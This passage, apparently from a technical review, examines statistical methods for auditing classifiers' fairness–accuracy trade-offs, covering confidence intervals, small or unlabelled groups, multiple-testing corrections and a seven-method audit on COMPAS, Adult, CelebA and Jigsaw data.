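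Theorem 3.4 gives only an upper limit, so better training might still remove the gap. Fallah and colleagues prove, in a simpler setting, that part of the extra error from learning from limited data is unavoidable. The October 2026 version of their paper studies linear regression with two groups, where the model predicts a number and the error is the squared difference from the true value. Their frontier consists of the pairs of group errors that no linear model can improve on, taking into account both errors and the difference between them. To choose a point on the frontier, a planner gives each group's error a weight, with weights that sum to 1, and minimises the weighted sum. The extra error is the amount by which the learned model's weighted error exceeds the lowest possible one.

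If the planner already knows how the features vary within each group, Fallah and colleagues can calculate the smallest worst-case cost that any method can guarantee. For two groups with equal weights, equal numbers of cases and similar features and noise, it is roughly

number of features × noise variance / number of cases

With 15 features, a noise variance of 1 and 1,500 cases, the extra error is about 0.01. It depends on how much the two groups' ideal models differ only if the planner also has to estimate how the features vary, which adds a second term proportional to the squared distance between the coefficients of the two ideal models. Under further assumptions about the features, ordinary least squares achieves the lowest possible worst-case extra error to within a constant factor.

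Their cost of learning differs from Δ, but comparing them helps separate two effects of estimation error, which can move a learned model along the frontier or away from it. The weighted error is at its minimum at the planner's target, so small errors in the coefficients raise it only in proportion to 1/n. Each group's error changes more, in proportion to 1/√n, and a decrease for one group comes with an increase for the other. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower error than the planner intended.

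The learned model strikes a different balance from the one the planner chose. This is a problem for the planner but harmless for an auditor, since a reference model that lands elsewhere on the frontier still shows where the frontier is. Only the distance from the frontier matters for the lower edge, and in this setting it shrinks like 1/n, faster than the rate in Theorem 3.4. That gives some reason to hope that training gaps are often smaller than the theorem guarantees, although classification with a yes-or-no disparity measure may behave differently.

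Fallah and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for all weights at once, so a planner can compare fitted models before choosing the weight. The bound includes a term for each group that shrinks with the square root of that group's sample size. If one group's sample is small, more data on the other group can't make the whole frontier accurate. An auditor collecting data to train a reference model faces the same constraint. When the groups' ideal models differ a lot and the planner has to estimate how the features vary, the analysis supports collecting similar numbers from both groups, even if the planner gives one group's error more weight.

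### A simulation with a known answer

Nobody can check whether a region contains the true curve on real data, so Taufiq and colleagues simulated a population for which they could calculate the curve. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 with equal probability and has one known feature, X. X is normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a mean of 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The true outcome is 1 if X is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, except that a random 10% of outcomes are reversed. The reversals make a perfect classifier impossible, so every disparity measure involves a trade-off.

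They trained the reference model on 5,000 cases and used another 2,000 as the calibration set. They computed the true curve by measuring rules that output 1 when X is above a cut-off, with cut-offs from −3 to 3, on 500,000 simulated cases, enough to make sampling error negligible. The reference model's curve was close to the true one. They tried four kinds of confidence interval, including Hoeffding's, and each gave a region that contained the true curve for all three disparity measures.

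This was an easy test for the lower edge. The set-up determines the accuracy and disparity of any cut-off, as these three examples show:

| Cut-off | Accuracy | Demographic parity disparity | Equal opportunity disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

Moving the cut-off away from 0.5 in either direction lowers both accuracy and demographic parity disparity, and cut-offs equally far from 0.5 give identical results. Every cut-off rule is therefore on the true curve for demographic parity. The reference model, a logistic regression on X alone, is also a cut-off rule, so its training gap is zero as long as it gives higher scores to larger values of X, however badly it was trained. For equal opportunity, a gap is possible but small in this example. At an accuracy of 0.70, the worse cut-off has less than 0.03 more disparity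 than the better one. The simulation therefore couldn't show what happens to the lower edge when the reference model is far from the curve.

Taufiq and colleagues also plotted the worst training gap as a fraction of the curve's height. They report that this fraction fell as the training set grew for all three measures, including demographic parity, where the true gap should be zero throughout. Any gap they measured there probably came from noise, and dividing by the curve's height magnifies noise where the curve is close to zero.

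The simulation is also weak evidence about coverage, because Taufiq and colleagues report only one draw of the calibration set. Even a region with only 50% coverage would contain the curve in half of such draws. The twelve combinations of interval and measure don't count as twelve separate successes, because they all use the same 2,000 cases. It would take 59 independent calibration sets without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that coverage is above 95%. This is easy with simulated data, because the same trained model can be reused with new calibration cases. A more informative test of the lower edge would use a population in which reference models often have large gaps, and count how often the procedure for guessing Δ fails.

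### The lower edge on income and COMPAS data

On real data, a model below the lower edge may mean that the edge is too high. Taufiq and colleagues checked for this on the Adult dataset, which has employment and demographic data on 48,842 people. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. They trained models with several fairness methods and counted how many fell below the lower edge when they used zero, two or five extra models to guess Δ. They computed the confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the calibration data.

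| Disparity measure and method | No extra models | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, separately trained models | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Equalized odds, kernel density method | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity, linear penalty | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity, separately trained models | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity, kernel density method | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Demographic parity, log-sigmoid penalty | 5% | 0% | 0% |

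The separately trained models use the same smoothed loss as the reference model, with a different λ for each. The other methods in the table smooth the disparity in different ways, and none of their models fell below the edge.

Without an adjustment, more than half of the separately trained models reached combinations that were unlikely to be achievable according to the region. The reference model had a training gap, perhaps partly because it could only move a cut-off. Two extra models were enough to correct the lower edge for every model in the comparison, and three more made no further difference. The share of models above the upper edge stayed the same throughout because Δ doesn't affect it.

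Part of this success was inevitable, because the procedure lowers the edge until all the extra models lie above it, and those models come from the same training recipe as the separately trained models in the table. The results for the other methods are better evidence, because the procedure does not force a model with a linear penalty to lie above the edge. But they show only that the edge was low enough for the methods that Taufiq and colleagues tried.

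Their results for equalized odds on the COMPAS data are harder to make sense of. According to the text, the reference model did better than the separately trained models, so the estimated gap was zero and the region needed no adjustment. Yet the accompanying table shows 80% of the separately trained models below the lower edge, whether with zero, two or five extra models. If that were correct, at least one of five extra models trained the same way would almost certainly have fallen below the edge (the chance that none would is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000), and the procedure would then have moved the edge down.

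The 80% is probably a misprint. The first table has 80% of the separately trained models below the region, 17% inside and 3% above. A second table for the same data and measure, based on the more conservative Bernstein intervals, has 10% below, 87% inside and 3% above. For every other method, the two tables differ by at most four percentage points. If someone swapped the figures for "below" and "inside", the first table should have 17% below and 80% inside, which fits the second table well.

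Even the lower figures don't support the claim that the region needed no adjustment. If 10% of separately trained models lie below the edge, there is an 81% chance that neither of two randomly chosen extra models will, and the procedure will then estimate the gap as zero. Across the four real datasets, Taufiq and colleagues found that two extra models changed the lower edge for only 2 of 12 curves, and concluded that the procedure avoids unnecessary caution. The result could also mean that two models were too few to find the gaps.

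## Small calibration sets and missing group labels

Extra models can correct the lower edge, but both edges also depend on the calibration set. In their main experiments, Taufiq and colleagues used a tenth of each dataset for calibration, about 620 records for COMPAS and 4,900 for the income data. Records used for calibration can't be used for training, so with little data the reference model may be poor and the region wide at the same time, as Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge.

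### Which cases belong in the calibration set

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent measurements whose expected value is the model's true accuracy, and cases used in training don't meet this condition. For example, a model might memorise its 2,000 training cases but get only about 66% of new ones right. Its measured accuracy on the training cases is 1.00, so Hoeffding's formula gives a lower bound of 0.97. The bound should be above the true accuracy at most 2.5% of the time, but for this model it always is.

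Milder overfitting shifts the bounds in the same direction. If the auditor measures the reference model on its own training data, the upper edge is too low and extends too far to the right, so the auditor may flag good models. If the developer trained the audited model on the calibration cases, the error makes that model look better than it is, and the auditor may fail to flag a bad model. This is a particular risk with public datasets such as COMPAS, because the auditor may not know which records the developer used.

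The calibration cases must also come from the population in which the model is used. Suppose an auditor of a Broward County model calibrates on another county, where both groups reoffend equally often. Very accurate models may have almost no demographic parity disparity there, so the upper edge of the region would be close to zero. Even a perfect classifier has a disparity of 0.12 in Broward County, so the auditor would flag it. More records from the other county would only narrow the region around the wrong curve.

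### Four kinds of interval

The width of most intervals depends on how much the measurements vary as well as how many there are. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks. Reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the performance measure. They argue that a method's intervals should first contain the true value at the stated rate, and only then be narrow.

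Taufiq and colleagues tried four kinds of confidence interval. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the variance of the measurements, so a model that is right 99% of the time gets the same margin of error as one that is right half the time.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. For an average of n measurements with variance σ² and range w,

P( expected value − average ≥ δ ) ≤ exp( −nδ² / (2σ² + 2wδ/3) )

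(Taufiq and colleagues print a version for sums that lacks the factor n in the variance term.) When the variance is small, the margin can be much narrower than Hoeffding's, and the guarantee still holds at any sample size. The difficulty is that the auditor doesn't know σ². As *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out, simply substituting the sample variance s² does not always give a valid interval. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality solves this with a wider margin:

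δ = √( 2s² ln(2/β) / n ) + 7w ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows but dominates in small samples. According to *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019), the bound is then often larger than 1 and uninformative. With ten measurements, a range of 1 and β = 0.025, the second term alone is 1.14.

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent measurements are approximately normally distributed. The margin is a multiple of the standard error:

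δ = z × √( s² / n )

where z is 1.96 for β = 0.025. The bootstrap instead draws n cases from the calibration set with replacement, recalculates the accuracy or disparity, and repeats this many times. The auditor reads the bounds from the spread of the results.

Normal and bootstrap intervals are approximate and can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. If a model gets every question right, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, which uses a different approximation, or a Bayesian one. The Clopper–Pearson interval has guaranteed coverage at any sample size because it uses the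 exact distribution of the number of correct answers, but they consider it too wide.

The table gives the margins for the earlier worked example, with 1,000 people in each group. Each bound may fail with probability 0.025, and for the disparity margins this probability is split between errors in the two directions.

| Interval | Accuracy margin | Disparity margin | Holds at any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
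| Hoeffding | 0.030 | 0.094 | Yes |
| Bernstein, largest possible variance | 0.031 | 0.069 | Yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.036 | 0.095 | Yes |
| Normal approximation | 0.021 | 0.050 | No |
| Bootstrap | about 0.021 | about 0.050 | No |

Bernstein's inequality doesn't help with accuracy in this example, because a model that is right about two thirds of the time has close to the maximum variance. It does help with disparity, even without an estimate of the variance. The difference between two paired people's answers has a variance of at most 1/2 if the answers are independent and each is 0 or 1, but Hoeffding's formula allows for a variance of up to 1.

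For accuracy, an auditor can get a guarantee with almost no increase in the interval's width. The Clopper–Pearson and normal lower bounds for the reference model are both about 0.639. The choice between a guarantee and a narrow interval therefore matters mainly for disparity.

### The same audit with normal intervals

In the worked example, the auditor could not flag the audited model under the full rule using Hoeffding's bounds, but can using normal intervals. To calculate these intervals, suppose the reference model outputs 1 for 55% of one group and 45% of the other, and the audited model outputs 1 for 61% and 39%.

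| | Measured value | Margin | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, accuracy | 0.66 | −0.021 | 0.639 |
| Reference model, disparity | 0.10 | +0.044 | 0.144 |
| Audited model, accuracy | 0.61 | +0.021 | 0.631 |
| Audited model, disparity | 0.22 | −0.043 | 0.177 |

The audited model's most favourable position is an accuracy of 0.631 and a disparity of 0.177. The reference model's upper edge for disparity is 0.144 at accuracies up to 0.639, so the auditor flags the audited model. These disparity margins allow for error in one direction only. Allowing for both directions, as in the Hoeffding calculation, changes the disparity bounds to 0.150 for the reference model and 0.171 for the audited model, which the auditor still flags.

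With 1,000 people per group and rates near one half, the normal approximation is accurate enough here. Hoeffding's bounds were too wide to flag the model, and an auditor using only them would have needed about 2,500 people per group to reach the same conclusion. An auditor who needs a strict guarantee, for instance in a legal dispute, may still need that larger sample.

Taufiq and colleagues report that the normal, Bernstein and bootstrap regions, a list that omits Hoeffding's, were informative with as few as 500 calibration cases for COMPAS and 1,000 for the other datasets. "Informative" is a modest standard, though. With 500 COMPAS records, or about 250 per group, the normal margins are roughly 0.04 for accuracy and 0.09 for disparity. To flag a model under the full rule, the auditor would need a single reference model with measured accuracy about 0.08 higher and measured disparity about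 0.17 lower than the audited model's. The rule could therefore catch a very poor model, but few carefully trained models would be that far from the curve.

### When one group is small

For disparity, the size of the smaller group matters more than the total number of cases. The worked example paired people from the two groups, which leaves part of a larger group unused. The auditor can instead bound each group's rate separately, then subtract the lower bound on one rate from the upper bound on the other to get an upper bound on the difference. Each bound is allowed half the permitted failure probability.

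Hoeffding's inequality also offers a third way, because its general form allows measurements with different ranges. In a group of n₁ people, each person's answer changes the group's rate by at most 1/n₁. Applied to both groups at once, the inequality gives

δ = √( (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) × ln(1/β) / 2 )

This method uses everyone's data and needs no pairing. The table compares the methods for 2,000 people, with equal groups and with a small minority, again allowing for errors in both directions.

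| Method | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,900 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Hoeffding bounds | 0.101 | 0.196 |
| Pairs, Hoeffding | 0.094 | 0.296 |
| Both groups at once, Hoeffding | 0.066 | 0.152 |
| Normal approximation, rates near one half | 0.050 | 0.115 |

Pairing is slightly better than separate bounds when the groups are the same size and much worse when they aren't. Taufiq and colleagues warn that discarding data could make the intervals loose, but pairing makes them looser than necessary even when no data is discarded, because it treats each difference as one measurement with a range of 2 and ignores that the two answers are independent. Applying the inequality to both groups at once is better in both columns.

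The smaller group limits precision whatever method the auditor uses. Adding a million people to the group of 1,900 would reduce the normal margin only from 0.115 to 0.112, whereas adding 100 people to the smaller group would reduce it to 0.083. The problem is worse for equal opportunity. A sample of 500 COMPAS records would include about 250 defendants from the second group. If 39% of them reoffended, the rate for white defendants in ProPublica's figures, the comparison would use only those people, fewer than 100.

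The normal approximation also becomes less reliable as groups shrink. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses it only if at least 30 people get a positive answer and at least 30 get a negative one, both inside the group and outside it. A group of 100 in which 10 people get a positive answer does not meet this requirement. For such groups, the paper uses a Bayesian method, which combines the counts with a prior assumption about the rates.

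Some groups are too small for the paper's test to detect a disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets a negative answer, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to detect one, even if every member gets a negative answer. Finding no disparity in a smaller group is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

### Reading more than one point of the curve

Taufiq and colleagues prove a pointwise guarantee, which covers one setting of λ at a time. An auditor who draws the whole region, or picks the setting that makes the audited model look worst, relies on many bounds at once.

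Suppose the auditor tries 40 settings. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 lower bounds on accuracy failed would be 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%. But the auditor measures every setting on the same people, so the errors are strongly correlated and the real chance is lower. The auditor can't calculate that chance from α.

One solution is to fix the 40 values of λ before looking at the calibration data and divide the permitted failure probability among them. Each bound may then fail with probability α/80. The accuracy margin at 2,000 cases becomes

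√( ln(1,600) / 4,000 ) ≈ 0.043

compared with 0.030 for a single setting. With 1,000 pairs, the disparity margin grows from 0.094 to 0.127.

The wider margins give the auditor an upper edge that is correct along the whole curve at once, with probability at least 1 − α. Each setting's bound also applies at every lower accuracy, so if all 40 are correct, the staircase they form is correct between the grid points too. A finer grid would make the steps smaller but the margins wider. (Privacy audits use bands for continuous curves, which need a different argument.)

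A union bound requires the grid of λ values to be fixed in advance. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) note that their own method, which estimates the best trade-off any classifier could reach, does not meet this condition because it chooses each new λ after seeing the disparity at the last one. They suggest that a bound for all values of λ at once may be possible, because their classifiers differ only in their cut-offs.

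The alternative is to choose a setting on one half of the calibration set and calculate its bounds on the other. The ordinary bounds apply because the second half played no part in the choice. With 1,000 cases left, the accuracy margin is again 0.043. The two margins match because the correction raises the number inside the logarithm in Hoeffding's formula from 40 to its square, 1,600. This doubles the logarithm, which has the same effect on the margin as halving the sample. For disparity, splitting gives a margin of 0.132 instead of 0.127. With many more than 40 settings, splitting would give the smaller margins, but its bounds cover only the chosen setting, not the whole curve.

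With normal intervals, splitting the data is already better at 40 settings, because the correction multiplies the accuracy margin by 1.65 and halving the data multiplies it by only 1.41.

Wider bounds can change the result of an audit. After the correction for 40 settings, the reference model's normal bounds in the worked example move from 0.639 and 0.144 to 0.626 and 0.172. Its accuracy bound is now below the audited model's upper accuracy bound of 0.631, so this reference setting no longer supports the flag. Suppose instead that the auditor chooses the setting on 500 cases, calculates its bounds on the other 1,500, and measures the audited model, which involved no choice, on all 2,000. If the measured values are the same, the reference bounds are about 0.636 and 0.150, and the flag stands. Choosing the setting on the training data avoids both the correction and the split.

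### Predicted group labels

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows everyone's group, but lenders often don't. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US rules generally bar lenders from collecting an applicant's race for credit other than mortgages. Regulators have therefore relied on predictions of race, most prominently in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, predicts a person's race from how common their surname is in each racial group and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. It assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false if relatives live near each other.

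Treating predicted groups as real ones distorts the disparity, because each predicted group contains some members of the other. Let c₁ be the share of people labelled as group 1 who belong to it, and c₀ the same share for group 0. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's answers among people of the same true group,

disparity with predicted labels = | c₁ + c₀ − 1 | × true disparity

With both shares at 80%, the auditor measures only 60% of the true disparity, so the COMPAS demographic parity disparity of 0.24 would appear as 0.14. Even at 90%, it would appear as 0.19. Xin and colleagues derive the corresponding result for regression analyses, where misclassification mixes the groups' effects even if the predictions are accurate overall.

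If the shrinkage were always this simple, it would do little harm to an audit against a trade-off curve. If the auditor used predicted labels for both the reference model and the audited model, both disparities would shrink by the same factor. The audited model would still be above the upper edge only if it had more disparity than necessary.

However, labelling errors are often related to the model's answers, and can then create a disparity where none exists. For example, a model might give the answer 1 to half of each of two groups of 100 people. A predictor labels 80% of each group correctly, but the 20 people it mislabels in group 1 all have the answer 0, and the 20 it mislabels in group 0 all have the answer 1. Then 70% of the people labelled as group 1 have the answer 1, compared with 30% of those labelled as group 0, which gives a measured disparity of 0.40.

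Less extreme versions of this are likely when the predictor and the model use the same facts, such as where a person lives. In data on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, Xin and colleagues found that disparities could look smaller or larger with predicted race than with self-reported race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) adds that the bias depends on how confident a prediction must be before the auditor assigns a label. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that predictions alone generally can't determine the disparity, however many cases there are, so the auditor needs at least some true labels.

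### Correcting the predictions with 50 known labels

Taufiq and colleagues tested a calibration set with known groups for only 50 people. For another 2,000 people in the COMPAS data, and 2,500 in the income and image data, they had only predicted groups. When the predictor was less than 90% accurate, confidence regions based on predicted labels missed parts of the trade-off curves they measured using everyone's true group. At 90% accuracy, the regions mostly contained those curves.

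Their correction splits the disparity into two parts:

true disparity = disparity with predicted labels + ε

where ε is the error that the predicted labels cause. The auditor estimates the first part from the large sample, which needs no true labels. For ε, the auditor calculates the disparity among the 50 people twice, with true and with predicted labels, and takes the difference. Each part gets its own interval, and adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives an interval for the true disparity. If each interval fails with probability at most α, the sum fails with probability at most 2α. Accuracy needs no correction, because measuring it doesn't require anyone's group.

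Taufiq and colleagues bootstrap the interval for ε, recalculating both disparities on each resample. If the predictor is always right, the two disparities are equal on every resample, so the interval has zero width. Separate Hoeffding intervals for the two disparities would not reflect this agreement and would give a wide interval for their difference even with a perfect predictor.

The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, which was designed for missing outcomes. Gao and Gronsbell (2025) describe it in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* as a way to reduce the variance of an estimate from a small labelled sample by using predictions for a large unlabelled one. Their own related method, also for missing outcomes, cut the variance by about half in audits of health records and medical images, which makes an interval about 30% narrower.

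How much the correction helps with missing group labels depends on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the groups are equal in size, the model outputs 1 for about half of each, and the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's outputs. If the predictor is wrong for a share e of people, the standard error of ε from n known labels is roughly 2√(e/n). The table shows the resulting margins, using a normal approximation, for 50 known labels and 2,500 predicted ones at 95% confidence overall.

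| Predictor's accuracy | Margin for ε | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 |

An auditor who used only the 50 known labels would have a margin of 0.28. The correction therefore widens the margin with an 80% accurate predictor and narrows it only slightly with a 90% accurate one. This is partly because adding the two margins makes the total larger than necessary. The two samples are independent, so the auditor could add their variances instead, which would reduce the total margin at 90% accuracy from 0.25 to about 0.18.

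Taufiq and colleagues found that the corrected regions contained the measured curves but were wider. Wide regions can easily contain the curves, so this result doesn't establish that the coverage is 95%. The bootstrap is also least reliable with 50 people. If the predictor is 95% accurate, there is an 8% chance that it labels all 50 correctly. Every resample then gives an ε of exactly zero, so the auditor makes no allowance for errors among the other 2,500 people.

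The 50 people must also be a random sample of the same population. If they chose to disclose their race, the predictor may make different errors for them than for everyone else, which would make the correction wrong. They also can't be people whose labels the auditor used to train the predictor, because it would appear too accurate. Collecting more true labels is more dependable, where the law allows it. With 400 true labels, an auditor who ignored the predictions would have a margin of about 0.10.

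## Seven fairness methods audited on four datasets

For their main audit, Taufiq and colleagues knew everyone's true group. They used each of seven methods for reducing disparity to train models on four datasets, and counted how many models fell above the confidence region. The two datasets new to this report are CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities, and Jigsaw, which contains online comments labeled for toxicity.

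| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Groups | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending | African American defendants, all others | Logistic regression |
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Men, women | Logistic regression |
| CelebA | 202,599 | Smiling | Men, women | Small image network |
| Jigsaw | 107,106 | Toxic comment | Comments about men, about women | BERT, a language model |

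In Jigsaw, the group is the gender that a comment mentions, not the gender of its author. A model has a disparity if, for example, it marks comments about women as toxic more often than comments about men. The calibration set was a tenth of each dataset, or about 20,000 cases for CelebA.

The audit covered demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. For equalized odds, Taufiq and colleagues average the gaps for the two true outcomes, so a disparity of 0.10 can mean two gaps of 0.10, or one of 0.20 and one of zero. The general formula behind their intervals takes the absolute value of a single sum, which equals this average only if both gaps have the same sign.

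| Method | How it limits disparity |
|---|---|
| Separately trained models | Use the reference model's smoothed penalty, with a new model for each penalty weight |
| Linear penalty | Penalises the difference between the groups' average raw scores |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | Does the same with the logarithm of the predicted probability |
| Kernel density method | Fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and penalises the disparity calculated from it |
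| Reductions | Turns a limit on disparity into a series of classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others |
| Adversarial training | Trains a second model to guess a person's group from the first model's output, and the first model to prevent this |
| Randomized threshold optimizer | Trains an ordinary classifier, then adjusts its predictions to meet a limit on disparity |

Tracing a curve with one of these methods takes about 40 models and, on average, nearly three days of computing, compared with under two hours for the single reference model. Times range from a few minutes per model on COMPAS to over five hours on Jigsaw. The threshold optimizer takes less time than the other methods because it trains one classifier and then adjusts it 40 times, taking about ten minutes each time. Using the reference model saves time only in drawing the region, since an auditor still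 needs a method's own models to audit that method.

### Results with and without the models' own noise

The first column of results uses each model's measured position, as the simple flagging rule does. The second uses its most favourable position, as the full rule does.

| Method | Measured position above the region | Most favourable position above the region |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
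| Randomized threshold optimizer | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel density method | 3% | 0% |
| Separately trained models | 2% | 2% |

The reference model was always inside the region, but this is almost automatic, because the region surrounds its own measurements.

More than half of the flags for adversarial training disappear in the second column, and the method drops from first place to third. The first column is therefore a poor guide to which method is worst, because it counts both models that are clearly above the region and models that may be there by chance. Adversarial training seems to have had many of the latter. Still, in both columns, auditors would often flag the top three methods and rarely flag the kernel density method or the separately trained models.

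Taufiq and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but noise can't be the only difference between them. The second analysis uses each model's least favourable position, which has lower accuracy and higher disparity than the measured one. This change alone can't raise the share of models below the region, but that share rose from 1% to 8% for the linear penalty, from 0% to 5% for the log-sigmoid penalty and from 0% to 3% for the separately trained models. The two analyses must have used different regions, different models or different ways of averaging, which may also explain some of the drop in flags.

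### Variation behind the averages

The percentages above the region vary widely between datasets and fairness measures. Each cell below gives them for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, in that order, using measured positions.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | CelebA | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 64, 64 | 82, 73, 73 | 91, 0, 0 |
| Randomized threshold optimizer | 33, 4, 11 | 67, 50, 60 | 44, 55, 29 | 50, 38, 43 |
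| Log-sigmoid penalty | 75, 62, 55 | 73, 91, 35 | 0, 27, 27 | 60, 71, 60 |
| Reductions | 17, 20, 30 | 87, 83, 90 | not reported | not reported |
| Linear penalty | 18, 0, 24 | 40, 50, 60 | 12, 3, 3 | 24, 27, 27 |
| Kernel density method | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 9, 0 | 8, 17, 25 |
| Separately trained models | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 12, 53, 13 |

Overall, 45% of the adversarially trained models were above the region, but that figure doesn't describe the results on any single dataset. None of the models trained on COMPAS were above it, while on Jigsaw the share was 91% for one fairness measure and zero for the other two. Among the separately trained models, 2% were above the region overall, but the share was 53% for equal opportunity on Jigsaw.

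The size of the calibration set explains some of this. With about 620 COMPAS cases, the normal margin for demographic parity is roughly 0.08, so a model can have noticeably more disparity than the reference model and still fall inside the region. Size doesn't explain everything, because CelebA has the largest calibration set but fewer flags than Adult for most methods.

The overall shares are also not plain averages of these results. For the log-sigmoid penalty, the overall share is 33%, but the results average 53%. For reductions, the overall share is 21%, but the six reported results average 55%, and the average would still be 27% if the six missing results were all zero. Taufiq and colleagues don't explain how they combined the results.

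Some shares may be based on very few models. For adversarial training on Adult and CelebA, every percentage is a multiple of one eleventh, after rounding, which suggests as few as 11 models per comparison instead of 40. With 11 models, a single model changes the share by nine percentage points.

### False flags across many models

Seven methods with 40 models each would give an auditor 280 models to test against one region. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) reports a larger audit of representations from more than 1,000 pretrained models, which found that most current approaches were far from the estimated frontier.

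Suppose that all 280 models are exactly on the curve and that the auditor uses the full rule with α = 0.05. A false flag can only happen if the upper edge is too low or the model's own bounds fail. At least 95% of calibration sets give an upper edge that causes no false flags, but because all the models share that edge, an unlucky calibration set could cause dozens.

Each model adds a new risk that its own bounds will fail. If they fail for 5% of models, the auditor can expect up to 14 false flags from this cause. If the failures were independent, the chance of having no failures would be less than one in a million. In practice, similar models tend to fail together when the auditor measures every model on the same people.

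To limit the chance of even one false flag among m models, the auditor can again use the union bound:

P( any false flag ) ≤ α(region) + m × α(model)

The region's chance of error counts only once toward the overall limit, however many models the auditor tests. With 280 models and an overall limit of 10%, the region can keep its 5%, and the remaining 5% is split equally among the models, about 0.018% each. In the earlier example with 1,000 people per group, Hoeffding's accuracy margin for the audited model grows from 0.030 to 0.048, and the disparity margin, using the formula for both groups at once, from 0.066 to 0.100. The reference model's margins don't change. If the auditor uses the reference model at 40 settings, its bounds need the correction for 40 settings, but only once. With normal intervals, the margin for each audited model nearly doubles, from 1.96 to 3.75 standard errors, and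 the normal approximation is less reliable that far from the average.

An auditor who would accept some false flags can instead limit the expected share of flags that are false. One way is to compute the region on half of the calibration set and measure the models on the other half. A model's p-value is then the smallest failure probability for its own two bounds at which the full rule would still flag it. If the auditor applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values at level q, the expected share of false flags is at most q plus the chance that the region's upper edge is wrong. The p-values depend on each other because they are computed from the same people's data. A stricter version of the procedure allows for any dependence, but with 280 models it divides q by about 6.

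The audited model may also share some of its error with the reference model. Taufiq and colleagues don't say whether they measured both on the same calibration cases in this audit. For two models measured on the same people, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* gives an approximation for the variance of the difference between their disparities, d₁ and d₂:

var(d₁ − d₂) ≈ var(d₁) + var(d₂) − 2s × covariance

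The covariance is between the signed gaps, and s is 1 if both models favour the same group and −1 if they favour different groups. If the models' errors move together, sharing the data therefore makes the comparison more precise when they favour the same group and less precise when they favour different groups.

The same paper shows that the upward bias in measured disparity doesn't cancel out when two models are compared. With groups of 500 and 2,000 people, a model with no disparity has a measured disparity of 0.020 on average, while a model with a disparity of 0.05 has almost no bias, so the measured difference between them is about 0.03 instead of 0.05. An auditor using a reference model with very little disparity will tend to underestimate how much worse other models are.

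### Rectangles and ellipses

The full rule uses a rectangle that covers every accuracy up to the upper bound U′ and every disparity from the lower bound L′ upwards. Taufiq and colleagues show that it contains the audited model's true position with probability at least 1 − α. Only the corner (U′, L′) matters for flagging. The rectangle is simple to calculate and does not require knowing how errors in accuracy and disparity are related, but using the corner means assuming that the model is better than measured on both accuracy and disparity.

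A joint treatment can be much less cautious. Suppose the upper edge near the audited model is a straight line that rises by 0.02 for every 0.01 of accuracy. What matters then is a single quantity:

disparity − 2 × accuracy

In the example with 1,000 people per group, the disparity and twice the accuracy each have a standard error of 0.022. With a 95% confidence rectangle, the measured position must be at least 0.086 above the edge. A normal margin for the combined quantity is 0.051 if the two errors are unrelated. It falls to 0.036 if their correlation is 0.5, because a sample that makes the model look more accurate then also tends to make it look less fair, so the errors partly cancel. If the correlation is −0.5, the margin is 0.062.

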